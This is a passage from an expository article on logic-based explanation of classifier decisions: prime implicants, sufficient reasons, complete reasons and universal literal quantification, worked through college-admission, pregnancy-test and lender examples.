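# Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions and the Instance-Abstraction View of Explanation

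## Classifiers as logical functions, and three questions about a decision

A classifier is a program that assigns a case to one of a fixed list of classes, based on a description of the case. Lenders use classifiers to approve or decline loans, and doctors use them to help diagnose disease. Most modern classifiers are built with machine learning, in which a training procedure fits a model to past cases and no one writes down the rule the model follows. When a lender uses such a model to decline an applicant, it may be unable to tell her why. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to give reasons for such decisions.

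One branch of the field answers these questions with symbolic logic. It treats a classifier as a function from inputs to classes, describes that function with logical formulas, and derives explanations from the formulas by proof. Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed much of the theory with co-authors, and *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) sets it out as a single system. The approach is attractive because it can guarantee that the facts cited in an explanation are enough for the decision, or needed for it, provided the formulas describe the classifier correctly. Popular tools such as LIME and Anchor treat the classifier as a black box, and Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, point out that the resulting explanations are approximations that lack this guarantee.

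### A probabilistic model as a function on eight inputs

A probabilistic classifier makes a good first example because it is the kind that seems least like a logical function. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche 2012, first presented in 2003) studies a model that judges whether a patient is pregnant from a urine test (U), a blood test (B) and a scan (S), each positive or negative. The model is a naive Bayes classifier, which means it treats the test results as independent of one another given whether the patient is pregnant. It computes the probability of pregnancy given the three results and answers "yes" if that probability is at least 0.90.

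The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Each test result then adds a fixed weight to a starting value:

$$\log O(\text{yes}\mid u,b,s)=\log O(\text{yes})+w_u+w_b+w_s,\qquad w_u=\log\frac{\Pr(u\mid\text{yes})}{\Pr(u\mid\text{no})}$$

and likewise for $w_b$ and $w_s$. Before any test, the model puts the probability of pregnancy at 0.87, which is a log-odds of about 1.90. The urine test misses 27% of pregnancies and gives a false alarm for 10.7% of patients who are not pregnant, so a positive result adds $\log(0.73/0.107)$, about 1.92, and a negative one subtracts about 1.20. The threshold of 0.90 sits at 2.197. A patient with a positive urine test and a negative blood test stands at a probability of 0.948 before the scan. A negative scan pulls her down to about 0.65, and the answer is "no". Had her blood test been positive as well, she would have ended at about 0.965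 in spite of the negative scan, and the answer would have been "yes".

The model is numerical, but three tests with two outcomes each allow only eight combinations of results, and the model gives each combination a fixed answer. Checking all eight shows that the answer is "yes" exactly when the scan is positive or the blood and urine tests are both positive, which covers five combinations. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) makes the same observation about neural networks, which can be numerical inside and learned from data and still implement a discrete function. Its example is a network that reads handwritten digits from a 16 by 16 grid of black or white pixels. The network has $2^{256}$ possible inputs, too many to list in a table, but a formula can still describe what the network does with them.

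The pregnancy rule stays the same even when the numbers behind it change considerably. No combination of test results gives a probability between 0.65 and 0.965, so any threshold in that gap produces the same decisions. Chan and Darwiche calculated that the starting probability could be anywhere from 0.684 to just under 0.970 without changing any decision. A better urine test, with a 10% false-negative rate and a 5% false-positive rate, would not change any decision either. Models with different parameters can therefore be the same classifier, which is a fair reason to explain the function rather than the parameters.

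The step does discard how close a patient came to the threshold. The patient at 0.65 is more likely pregnant than not, but the function records only "no" for her. Any explanation derived from the function is about the model's answer, not about why the patient is or is not pregnant.

### Class formulas

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, illustrate the theory with a small classifier for college admissions. It takes four yes/no facts about an applicant:

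- E: passed the entrance exam
- F: is a first-time applicant
- G: has a high grade point average (GPA)
- W: has work experience

They extracted the classifier's rule from a Bayesian network, the broader family of probabilistic models to which naive Bayes belongs. The classifier admits an applicant exactly when this formula holds:

$$E\wedge(\neg F\vee G\vee W)$$

Here $\wedge$ is "and", $\vee$ is "or" and $\neg$ is "not". The applicant must have passed the exam and must also have at least one of a previous application, a high GPA or work experience.

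Each of E, F, G and W is a *feature*, an input variable. A *characteristic* is a feature together with its value, such as "has work experience" or "has no work experience". An *instance* gives every feature a value. Here an instance is a complete application, such as (E, not-F, not-G, W), and there are sixteen possible instances. The *decision* is the class the classifier assigns to an instance, here admission or rejection.

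The formula above is the *class formula* for admission, because it is true of exactly the instances that the classifier admits, seven of the sixteen. The class formula for rejection, "not-E or (F and not-G and not-W)", is true of the other nine. In his 2023 tutorial, Darwiche defines a classifier as a set of class formulas, one for each class, with every instance satisfying exactly one of them. The definition allows any number of classes. In *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Zhang and Darwiche (2026) construct class formulas for models that choose the most probable of several classes.

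The definition needs a small change for random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote, because votes can tie. If two of five trees vote for one class, two for another and the fifth for a third, Ji and Darwiche count the instance as a member of both leading classes, so it satisfies both class formulas. A numeric feature such as age can take infinitely many values, but a decision tree compares it with only a few cut-offs, so all the ages between two neighbouring cut-offs can be treated as one value.

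Extracting the formula from a numerical model is a separate and sometimes computationally intensive step. After that, the theory of explanation uses only the formula.

### Literals, terms, clauses and strength

A *literal* restricts one feature to some of its possible values, and it is *simple* if it allows only one value. For a yes/no feature F, the only literals are F and not-F, and both are simple. A feature like blood type also has literals such as "A or B", which are not simple. A *term* joins literals with "and", as in "E and G". A *clause* joins them with "or", as in "not-F or G or W". No feature may appear twice in a term or clause.

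A *negation-free formula* is built from literals using only "and" and "or", nested in any way. The admission formula qualifies because not-F counts as a literal, namely the feature F with the value "no". The formula "not (E and G)" does not qualify, although its equivalent "not-E or not-G" does. The papers call such formulas NNF, for negation normal form, but their usage varies a little. Zhang and Darwiche describe the same kind of formula as one that allows negation only next to variables. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024), which also treats a classifier as a function on instances, defines a "literal" as a single feature with a single value, or a characteristic.

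One formula is *stronger* than another if the first implies the second, meaning that every instance satisfying the first also satisfies the second. The implied formula is the *weaker* of the two, and it covers more cases. For example, "E and G" is stronger than "E", and four instances satisfy "E and G" while eight satisfy "E". Shortening a term weakens it, as when "E and G" becomes "E", but shortening a clause strengthens it, as when "E or G" becomes "E".

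### Prime implicants and prime implicates

An *implicant* of a formula is a term that implies it. "E and not-F and G" is an implicant of the admission formula, because the classifier admits everyone who meets those three conditions. One of the conditions is superfluous, though. Without G, the term still guarantees admission. Nothing further can go: an applicant who passed the exam may be a first-timer with neither a high GPA nor work experience, and an applicant who has applied before may have failed the exam. "E and not-F" is therefore a *prime implicant*, an implicant that cannot be weakened any further without ceasing to be one. Darwiche and Hirth list all the prime implicants of both class formulas:

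| Decision | Prime implicants of its class formula |
|---|---|
| Admission | E and not-F |
| | E and G |
| | E and W |
| Rejection | not-E |
| | F and not-G and not-W |

Conversely, an *implicate* is a clause that the formula implies, so every admitted applicant satisfies it. "E or G" is an implicate of the admission formula, but "E" alone is a stronger one. A *prime implicate* is an implicate that cannot be strengthened without ceasing to be one. The admission formula has two prime implicates, "E" and "not-F or G or W", and an applicant who violates either is rejected.

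These two clauses are the negations of the prime implicants of rejection. For example, negating "F and not-G and not-W" reverses each literal and changes "and" to "or", which gives "not-F or G or W". The same correspondence holds for every formula and its negation, so negating a condition that guarantees one decision gives a condition that must hold for the opposite decision.

### Greg, Susan and the three questions

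Darwiche and Hirth consider two applicants. Greg passed the exam, has applied before, does not have a high GPA and has work experience (E, not-F, not-G, W). Susan passed the exam, is a first-time applicant, has a high GPA and has no work experience (E, F, G, not-W). The classifier admits both, though they have only the exam result in common. Greg meets the second half of the formula in two ways, through his earlier application and through his work experience, while Susan meets it only through her GPA.

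The applicants' features do not determine these decisions on their own, so an explanation of Greg's admission has to draw on the class formula as well as his features. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, had earlier used the same four features in a naive Bayes model with a threshold of 0.50. In that model, a first application counts in the applicant's favour, and an applicant can fail the exam and still be admitted. An applicant with Greg's features gets a probability of about 0.12 and is rejected, while one with Susan's gets 0.61 and is admitted.

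Darwiche's tutorial poses three questions about any such decision:

1. What is the reason for the decision on this instance?
2. What minimal aspects of the instance guarantee the decision?
3. What minimal changes to the instance would produce a different decision?

For Greg, the second question is how much of his application an admissions officer could black out and still be certain that the classifier would admit him. The third is what would have had to be different for the classifier to reject him. In both questions, a set is "minimal" if every member is needed, even if another set has fewer members. For example, the two prime implicants of rejection are both minimal, although one has a single literal and the other has three.

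The first question sounds like the everyday one, but it is the hardest to define precisely. Darwiche proposes answering it with a logical condition on the instance that is necessary and sufficient for the decision and captures what about the instance led to it. The word "necessary" needs care here, because Susan got in with neither of the two things that helped Greg meet the second requirement. Darwiche also holds that the answer to the first question is the basis for answering the other two, although Shih and colleagues had an answer to the second in 2018, two years before Darwiche and Hirth introduced the formula that answers the first.

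## What a sufficient reason is

The answer that Shih and colleagues gave to the second question in 2018 depends only on which decision the classifier gives to each possible input. Take an instance $x$ and a set $z$ of characteristics. The set is a *sufficient reason* for the decision on $x$ if it meets three conditions:

1. Every characteristic in $z$ belongs to $x$.
2. Every instance that has all the characteristics in $z$ gets the same decision as $x$.
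3. No proper subset of $z$ meets condition 2.

Darwiche and Hirth define the same notion through the formula for the decided class. They call a prime implicant of that formula a sufficient reason if it is true of the instance. If the classifier rejected the applicant, the formula is the one for rejection.

The two definitions agree when all features are yes/no. Any set of Greg's characteristics, joined by "and", is a term that is true of Greg. The term implies the admission formula exactly when the classifier admits every applicant who satisfies it, which is condition 2. Such a term can be weakened only by dropping literals, so "no weaker term is an implicant" is equivalent to condition 3. If a feature has more than two values, as blood type does, a term can also be weakened by replacing "A" with "A or B", so the prime-implicant definition must be limited to terms with simple literals.

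The prime implicants of the admission formula are (E, not-F), (E, G) and (E, W). Greg's application is (E, not-F, not-G, W), so his sufficient reasons are (E, not-F) and (E, W). Susan's is (E, F, G, not-W), so her only sufficient reason is (E, G).

The other definition gives the same result. Four possible applicants have both E and W, one for each combination of F and G, and the classifier admits all four. Neither characteristic is enough alone, because the classifier rejects some applicants who have E without W and some who have W without E.

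A sufficient reason is enough to guarantee the decision, but it may not be necessary. If Greg lost his work experience, (E, W) would no longer be true of him, but the classifier would still admit him because of (E, not-F).

### Two basic facts

Every decision has at least one sufficient reason. An instance's full set of characteristics guarantees the decision, since no other instance has them all. If a proper subset also guarantees it, we can replace the set with that subset and repeat. Because the instance has finitely many characteristics, we eventually reach a set with no proper subset that guarantees the decision, and that set is a sufficient reason. It is empty when the classifier gives every instance the same decision.

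Second, two instances that share a sufficient reason must get the same decision. Suppose $\tau$ is a sufficient reason for the decisions on both $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Then $\beta$ contains $\tau$, and every instance that contains $\tau$ gets the same decision as $\alpha$.

The proof requires only that $\beta$ has those characteristics, not that $\tau$ is a *reason* for $\beta$. But $\tau$ is also a sufficient reason for $\beta$, because whether $\tau$ is minimal depends on the classifier and not on the rest of the instance. For example, all four applicants with E and W share Greg's reason (E, W). The converse fails, since the classifier admits both Greg and Susan and they have no reason in common.

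### Three names

Shih and colleagues called the notion a *PI-explanation* (PI stands for prime implicant). Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) reached the same notion through abduction in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it, as when a doctor infers an infection from a fever. In logic, an abductive explanation is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with a background theory and, together with that theory, implies the observation.

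Ignatiev and colleagues took the encoded model as the theory, the instance's characteristics as the hypotheses and the prediction as the observation. The characteristics all come from one actual input, so the consistency check is unnecessary. The doctor does not yet know whether there is an infection, but Greg's work experience is already known. The remaining task is to find which of the known facts are enough for the prediction.

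Researchers in this area now call a sufficient reason an *abductive explanation*, often shortened to AXp. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) treats the two approaches as equivalent but prefers abduction as the more general framework. Abduction extends to models that output a number, where "the same decision" means an output within a chosen distance of the original.

Darwiche and Hirth adopted the name *sufficient reason* in 2020 to distinguish this kind of reason from others they were introducing. One of these was the complete reason, which joins all of a decision's sufficient reasons with "or". Darwiche later credited the 2020 paper with the first use of the name, although that paper cites another that had used it. The name has since spread to a related idea, "global" sufficient reasons, which concern a classifier's overall behaviour rather than its decision on one instance.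 Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2026) study these in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*.

### Finding a reason by deletion

Ignatiev and colleagues give a simple procedure for finding one sufficient reason. Start with all the instance's characteristics and go through them in some order. Drop each one and test whether the rest still guarantee the decision. If they do, leave it out; if not, put it back. For Greg, in the order E, not-F, not-G, W, the procedure runs as follows:

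| Dropped | What remains | Admission still guaranteed? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | not-F, not-G, W | No, the applicant may have failed the exam | Put E back |
| not-F | E, not-G, W | Yes | Leave it out |
| not-G | E, W | Yes | Leave it out |
| W | E | No, (E, F, not-G, not-W) is a rejection | Put W back |

The result is (E, W). If we test W before not-F, E stays as before, but W can be removed because E and not-F still guarantee admission. Not-G can be removed for the same reason. Not-F then has to stay because E alone does not guarantee admission, so the result is (E, not-F).

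One pass is enough because dropping more characteristics only adds to the instances that the remaining ones have to cover, so a characteristic needed at one step is still needed at every later step. The procedure therefore runs one test per characteristic. Each test searches for a counterexample, which is an instance that has all the remaining characteristics but gets a different decision. The difficulty of that search depends on the kind of classifier.

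A suitable order of removal can produce any of the decision's reasons. To produce a particular one, the order can start with everything outside that reason. All of these parts can be removed because the reason itself remains and guarantees the decision, and the process then stops removing anything because the reason is minimal.

For images, the order in which features are deleted can determine whether the explanation is useful to a person. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small neural networks to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. When they deleted pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the procedure removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. They concede that this explanation, though logically correct, may give a user no reasonable hint about why the network chose that digit. Deleting the pixels farthest from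 the centre first, or the dark pixels first, gave different explanations of the same decisions, and they suggest people may find these easier to interpret.

A sufficient reason has to rule out every alternative, sometimes using what is absent from the image. For example, none of the paper's explanations for the digit 1 followed its shape exactly. The strokes of a 1 often lie inside the area that some 3s cover, so the explanation also needs blank pixels outside the 1 to rule out a 3.

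The user of such a system sees one reason and may not know there are others. (E, W) and (E, not-F) meet the definition equally well, so whoever chooses the order determines which explanation Greg gets.

### Conditions that resemble a sufficient reason

The term (E, not-F, W) is true of Greg and guarantees his admission, but it is not a sufficient reason, because removing either not-F or W leaves a term that still guarantees admission. It is a non-prime implicant. Marques-Silva calls such a set a *weak* abductive explanation.

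Some authors also call these sets sufficient reasons. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) leaves minimality out of the definition, but notes that Darwiche and Hirth's original includes it. Under the looser definition, Greg's whole application is a sufficient reason for his admission, so finding a sufficient reason is trivial and the interesting problem is finding a small one. Theoretical computer scientists call a set of inputs that determines a function's output a *certificate*.

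A minimal reason also need not be the shortest one. An applicant with the characteristics (not-E, F, not-G, not-W) satisfies both prime implicants of rejection, (not-E) and (F, not-G, not-W). The shorter reason is easier to understand, but if she is told only that one, she may retake the exam, pass it and be rejected again for the longer one.

A decision on real data can have many sufficient reasons of different lengths. Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier to tell Republican from Democratic members of the US House of Representatives by their votes on 16 issues. For one congressman, whom the model correctly classified as a Republican, they found 30 sufficient reasons. The two shortest contained nine votes each. One of these included yes votes on a crime bill and on aid to El Salvador, and no votes on a ban on anti-satellite tests and on aid to the Nicaraguan contras.

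The difference in length between a reason found by deletion and the shortest reason varies. On the same voting data, Ignatiev and colleagues explained a neural network's decisions with an average of 4.56 votes when they used deletion and 3.46 when they searched for the shortest reasons. On a data set of glass types with nine features, the averages were 7.82 and 7.68 features.

A prime implicant of the right class formula can also fail to be a sufficient reason because it is false of the instance. The term (E, G) guarantees admission and contains nothing superfluous, but Greg does not have a high GPA, so it cannot be why the classifier admitted him. The naive Bayes voting model has 506 sufficient reasons across all its possible decisions, but only 30 of them apply to the congressman above.

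The last of these lookalikes is the path an instance follows through a decision tree, which tests one feature at a time until it reaches a decision. Darwiche and Hirth point out that each path can be written as a term, and a class as its paths joined by "or". But a path can include features that the decision doesn't need, so it may not be a sufficient reason. Suppose a tree implements the admission rule by testing E, F, G and W in that order, stopping as soon as the decision is settled. Susan's path is (E, F, G). This counts being a first-time applicant (F) among the grounds for admitting her, although it can only hurt an applicant under this rule. Someone with only the exam and work experience in her favour would follow the path (E, F, not-G, W), which is her whole application, when (E, W) is enough.

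Greg's path happens to be one of his reasons, (E, not-F). The tree stops there without testing his work experience, so his other reason does not appear on the path. Marques-Silva reports that the redundancy in tree paths can be arbitrarily large, and uses this to argue against the common claim that decision trees are interpretable as they stand. A weaker form of the claim still holds, since a path always guarantees the decision and one can shorten it by deleting conditions.

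### A reason that appears nowhere in the formula

Reading reasons off a formula is no safer than reading them off a tree. Take the rule

$$(p\wedge q)\vee(r\wedge\neg q)$$

and an instance in which $p$, $q$ and $r$ are all true. One sufficient reason is (p, q), which is there on the page. The other is (p, r). If $q$ is true, then $p$ makes the first half of the formula true, and if $q$ is false, then $r$ makes the second half true. Neither $p$ nor $r$ is enough alone: $p$ fails when $q$ and $r$ are both false, and $r$ fails when $q$ is true and $p$ is false.

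A hypothetical lender approves employed applicants with good credit and unemployed applicants with savings. A woman with a job, good credit and savings meets the first condition. But her credit and savings would have secured the loan with or without the job, even though that combination is not one of the lender's two conditions.

The terms (p, q) and (r, not-q) are both prime implicants, and joining them by "or" gives back the whole formula. Darwiche and Hirth call such a set a *cover* and warn that it can lead to incomplete explanations, because a cover may leave out prime implicants, as this one leaves out (p, r). The deletion procedure can still find (p, r) if it drops q first.

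### Three pixels out of 256

An early example on images shows how strong the guarantee is. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) describes a small convolutional neural network (one that scans an image with small filters) trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in black and white images of 16 by 16 pixels. It was 98.74% accurate. Every neuron outputs either 0 or 1, so the researchers could convert the whole network into an exact logical circuit and compute sufficient reasons from the circuit.

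For one test image of a 0 that the network had classified correctly, the shortest sufficient reason was three white pixels. As long as those three stay white, the network classifies the image as a 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are, so the same reason covers $2^{253}$ different images. For a test image of a 1, the shortest sufficient reason was larger and consisted of patches of black pixels to the left and right and two white pixels in the centre.

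A guarantee this broad can also be used to fool the network. The researchers kept the three white pixels and filled in the rest so that the image looked like a 1, and the network still answered "0". They also did the reverse, and report similar results for other pairs of digits. They believe the network had learned which pixels best separated the two digits in its training images, rather than the conceptual difference between a 0 and a 1.

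The accuracy figure doesn't reflect this because it measures the network's performance on digits that people wrote, whereas the sufficient reason covers every possible image, including many that nobody would write. It is debatable whether an explanation should have to cover all of those, but the fooling images were recognisable as digits, so the weakness is not limited to random noise.

Three pixels is probably an extreme case, because it was the shortest reason for a single image. Ignatiev and colleagues experimented with larger greyscale images and different networks, and the reasons they found by deletion contained about 64% of the pixels on average.

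Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the congressional votes and explained their classification of the same congressman with three to five votes, whereas the naive Bayes model had needed at least nine. They call the result impressive and suggest that the networks may generalise better. The three-pixel network is a reason to doubt that shorter reasons indicate better generalisation. A short reason means that a few facts settle the decision regardless of the rest, which may or may not be sensible. A classifier that labelled everyone "Republican" would have the shortest possible reason, the empty set.

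## The complete reason as an abstraction of the instance

Greg's two sufficient reasons, (E, not-F) and (E, W), each partly explain why the classifier admitted him, and a full explanation should cover both. For this, Darwiche looks for a condition that Greg meets, that guarantees admission, and that is as weak as possible. Greg's whole application satisfies the first two requirements, but it keeps every detail, including his lack of a high GPA, which cannot have helped him. A weaker condition leaves out details that the decision did not need, and what remains is an abstraction of the instance.

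### Why the weakest condition needs a limit

Without further restriction, the weakest condition that Greg satisfies and that guarantees admission is the class formula for admission, "E and (not-F or G or W)". Anything weaker would also cover someone the classifier rejects. But the same formula would then explain all seven admissions, which is why Darwiche calls the answer trivial. It gives the admissions rule but doesn't show how Greg met it, and it includes a high GPA, which he does not have.

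The remedy is to restrict the vocabulary. The *complete reason* for a decision is the weakest formula that guarantees the decision and uses only the instance's own characteristics, joined by "and" and "or". If $\mathcal{I}$ is the instance and $\Delta$ the class formula, the complete reason is the weakest such formula $\Gamma$ with

$$\mathcal{I}\models\Gamma\models\Delta,$$

where $\models$ means "implies". Greg's characteristics are E, not-F, not-G and W, and his complete reason is

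$$E\wedge(\neg F\vee W).$$

In words, he passed the exam, and he had applied before or had work experience. His GPA has dropped out.

If "not" were allowed, one could negate "no high GPA" to get "high GPA", and the weakest qualifying formula would again be the class formula. With "and" alone, there would be no single weakest condition, since (E, not-F) and (E, W) both guarantee admission and neither implies the other. When "or" is also allowed, joining two qualifying formulas with it gives another qualifying formula that is at least as weak as either. A finite set of characteristics yields only finitely many formulas that differ in meaning, so joining all the qualifying ones gives the weakest. The complete reason is therefore unique, apart from different ways of writing it.

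### The sufficient reasons, joined by "or"

Darwiche and Hirth originally defined the complete reason as all of a decision's sufficient reasons joined by "or". For Greg, that gives "(E and not-F) or (E and W)". Factoring out E gives the formula above.

The two definitions always agree. Any formula that uses only Greg's characteristics and guarantees admission can be multiplied out, as in algebra, into terms joined by "or", where each term is a set of his characteristics. Each term implies the formula, so it also guarantees admission and must contain at least one of his sufficient reasons. Anyone who satisfies the formula therefore satisfies one of those reasons, which means the formula implies the sufficient reasons joined by "or". That combination also uses only Greg's characteristics and guarantees admission, so it is the weakest such formula.

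Conversely, we can recover the sufficient reasons from the complete reason, because they are exactly its prime implicants. This needs a proof, since a formula can have prime implicants that are not among its written terms, such as (p, r) in the lender's rule $(p\wedge q)\vee(r\wedge\neg q)$. A step called *consensus* produces such terms. When one term contains $q$ and another contains not-$q$, the rest of the two terms combined is an implicant, provided it includes no contradiction. By a standard result, repeating this step until it yields nothing new, and discarding every term that contains a shorter one, produces all the prime implicants.

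Darwiche and Hirth's proof shows that consensus cannot combine any of Greg's sufficient reasons. They all come from one application, so no characteristic in one can have its opposite in another. None of them contains another, because each is minimal. The list is therefore already complete.

For the woman in the lender example, who has good credit ($p$), a job ($q$) and savings ($r$), the complete reason is $p\wedge(q\vee r)$, meaning that she has good credit and she has a job or savings. This describes her case more clearly than the lender's own rule, under which only the condition for employed applicants applies to her.

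A single formula can also be far shorter than the list of sufficient reasons it represents. Suppose a programme has ten requirements, each of which can be met in two ways, and one applicant meets all ten in both ways. She has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, sufficient reasons, because each reason picks one way per requirement. Her complete reason is ten clauses of two literals each. Complete reasons are not always this compact, and a long formula may be no easier for a person to read than a long list.

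For Susan the formula is just "E and G". Darwiche and Hirth (2022), in *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions*, reserve the word "because" for decisions like hers, which have only one sufficient reason. The classifier admitted Susan because she passed the exam and has a high GPA. They would not use "because" this way for Greg, since more than one set of his characteristics would have been enough to get him admitted.

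### Universal literal quantification

Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, introduced an operator that derives the complete reason directly from the class formula, avoiding the slow process of first finding every sufficient reason. The idea came from a remark by Pierre Marquis, whom Darwiche and Hirth credit with noticing that literal forgetting could express the complete reason. Literal forgetting is an older technique for removing information about one literal from a formula.

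The operator relies on *conditioning*. If $\varphi$ is a formula and $\ell$ a literal for a yes/no feature, $\varphi|\ell$ is what becomes of $\varphi$ when we take $\ell$ to be true and its opposite to be false. *Universal literal quantification* of $\ell$ is then

$$\forall \ell\cdot\varphi=(\ell\vee\varphi|\neg\ell)\wedge(\varphi|\ell).$$

Any formula $\varphi$ is equivalent to $(\ell\vee\varphi|\neg\ell)\wedge(\neg\ell\vee\varphi|\ell)$, so the operator drops $\neg\ell$ from the second half. The name can mislead, because quantifying a literal eliminates its opposite. Darwiche and Marquis prove that the result is the weakest formula that implies $\varphi$ and does not depend on $\neg\ell$. Quantifying all of an instance's characteristics, in any order, therefore gives the complete reason, which is the weakest formula that implies the class formula and does not depend on the opposite of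 any characteristic.

For Greg, $\varphi$ is the admission formula, and the step that matters is the one for not-G. Conditioning on not-G leaves $E\wedge(\neg F\vee W)$. Conditioning on G leaves just $E$, because a high GPA already satisfies the second requirement. Hence

$$\forall\neg G\cdot\varphi=(\neg G\vee E)\wedge E\wedge(\neg F\vee W)=E\wedge(\neg F\vee W).$$

The clause "not-G or E" is redundant once E is a clause by itself. Quantifying E, not-F and W leaves the formula unchanged because it contains none of their negations.

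When the class formula consists of clauses joined by "and", as this one does, a shortcut is to delete from each clause every literal that is false of the instance. For Greg, this removes G from "not-F or G or W". For Susan, it removes not-F and W, which leaves "E and G".

The shortcut works only for some forms of the formula. The lender's rule is written as terms joined by "or", and deleting not-$q$ from it would leave $(p\wedge q)\vee r$. This wrongly implies that savings are always enough, when the lender turns down an employed applicant with savings and bad credit. Deleting the whole term that contains not-$q$ would leave only $p\wedge q$, which omits the other sufficient reason, $p\wedge r$. Rewriting the rule as clauses first gives $(p\vee\neg q)\wedge(q\vee r)$, and deleting not-$q$ from that gives the correct answer, $p\wedge(q\vee r)$. This is partly why researchers convert classifiers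 into special kinds of circuit. For some of these circuits, the whole computation takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

The shortcut also reveals a slip in a published example. Zhang and Darwiche consider the class formula $(D\vee\neg E)\wedge(\neg D\vee\neg E\vee F)$ and the instance (D, not-E, not-F), where the letters stand for abstract features. They give the complete reason as $(D\vee\neg E)\wedge(\neg E\vee F)$. But neither not-D nor F is a characteristic of that instance, and deleting both leaves not-E as the complete reason. Their answer is correct for the instance (D, not-E, F), which is presumably the one they meant, since F is true in the modified instance they go on to discuss.

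Features with more than two values need only a small adjustment. In each clause, a literal that allows several values is narrowed to the instance's value if that value is among them, and is removed otherwise. Darwiche's tutorial gives an example with three features of three values each. The class formula is "(X is 2 or 3) and (X is 2, or Y is 2 or 3) and (Y is 2 or 3, or Z is 1)". For an instance with X = 2, Y = 2 and Z = 1, the complete reason is "X is 2, and Y is 2 or Z is 1". This omits the fact that X = 3 would also satisfy the first clause, which is the kind of information the general reason is designed to keep.

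### Which applicants satisfy Greg's complete reason

Quantifying a literal makes a formula stronger, so fewer instances satisfy it. Darwiche and Marquis interpret the operator as *selecting* instances from a class and identify exactly which ones it keeps. An applicant satisfies Greg's complete reason if the characteristics she shares with him are enough to guarantee admission, so that the classifier would still admit her after any changes to the features on which they differ. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) extends the result to features with any number of values.

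The classifier admits seven of the sixteen possible applicants, and six of them pass this test:

| Admitted applicant | Shared with Greg | Enough for admission? |
|---|---|---|
| E, not-F, not-G, W (Greg) | E, not-F, not-G, W | Yes |
| E, not-F, not-G, not-W | E, not-F, not-G | Yes |
| E, not-F, G, W | E, not-F, W | Yes |
| E, not-F, G, not-W | E, not-F | Yes |
| E, F, not-G, W | E, not-G, W | Yes |
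| E, F, G, W | E, W | Yes |
| E, F, G, not-W (Susan) | E | No |

If Susan's GPA were like Greg's, the classifier would reject her. The applicant in the row above also has a high GPA, but would be admitted without it because of their work experience.

The test has to allow several changes at once. Suppose an applicant passed the exam and has applied before but has neither a high GPA nor work experience. His complete reason is "E and not-F". A first-time applicant also passed the exam and has both a high GPA and work experience. If she lost either one of those two strengths, the classifier would still admit her because of the other, but if she lost both, it would reject her. No single change affects the decision, yet she rightly does not satisfy his complete reason, because she was admitted for strengths he lacks.

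An instance satisfies Greg's complete reason exactly when it shares a sufficient reason with him. An instance that gets the same decision without satisfying his complete reason therefore gets it for different reasons, as Darwiche and Hirth conclude about Susan. But sharing a reason does not neatly sort the instances in a class into groups. The applicant (E, F, G, W) shares the sufficient reason (E, W) with Greg and (E, G) with Susan, although Greg and Susan share no sufficient reason with each other.

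Complete reasons distinguish between some instances more finely than others, even in this small classifier. Each of the seven admissions has a different complete reason, because each applicant meets the second requirement with a different combination of an earlier application, a high GPA and work experience. The nine rejections share only three complete reasons. For seven of the rejected applicants, the complete reason is "not-E", since nothing else in their applications was enough to reject them.

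### In what sense the condition is necessary

Darwiche and Hirth describe the complete reason as a necessary and sufficient condition for explaining the decision. Darwiche's tutorial more briefly describes such conditions as "necessary and sufficient for decisions". Greg's complete reason is sufficient for admission because everyone who satisfies it gets in. But it is not necessary in the ordinary sense, since Susan got in without satisfying it. Only the class formula, which Darwiche set aside as a trivial answer, is both necessary and sufficient for admission in that sense.

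Darwiche and Hirth justify the phrase by considering what happens if we change the formula. If we weaken Greg's complete reason to "E and (not-F or G or W)", it still guarantees admission, but it now also covers passing the exam with a high GPA, which Greg doesn't have. If we instead strengthen the complete reason to "E and W", it leaves out his earlier application, which together with the exam would also have been enough. The complete reason covers every set of Greg's characteristics that guarantees admission, and no set containing a characteristic he lacks.

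The selection result makes the claim more exact. Satisfying Greg's complete reason is necessary and sufficient for an applicant to have enough in common with Greg to guarantee admission. This condition describes Greg as well as the classifier, as an explanation of his case should. The shorter phrase may lead readers to conclude that anyone who fails the condition will be rejected, which could badly mislead an applicant.

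For some instances the two senses coincide. If an applicant passed the exam, has applied before, and has both a high GPA and work experience, every literal in the admission formula is true of her. Deleting the false literals therefore removes nothing, and her complete reason is the whole class formula. Here the formula is not a trivial answer, because she can learn from it that she met the second requirement in all three possible ways.

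### Partly specified instances

A lender may want to decide before it knows everything about an applicant, because some facts are expensive to collect and the applicant may prefer to keep others private. Darwiche and Marquis call a partial description a *population*, because it stands for all the instances that fit it. A population is *decided* if the classifier gives every member the same decision.

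One example is a lender that considers whether an applicant has defaulted on a loan, has a guarantor, owns a home and has a high income. The lender grants a loan to everyone who has a guarantor and a high income, so that population is decided. People who have defaulted and do not own a home form an undecided population, because those among them with both a guarantor and a high income get the loan and the rest do not.

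The complete reason for a decided population is the weakest formula that guarantees the decision and uses only the characteristics in the description. We compute it from clauses by deleting the opposites of the stated characteristics, as before, and also *both* literals of every feature that the description leaves open, so that the explanation cannot rely on anything unknown.

Darwiche and Marquis apply this to a different admissions rule, which adds a feature R for coming from a rich hometown. Its class formula for rejection is

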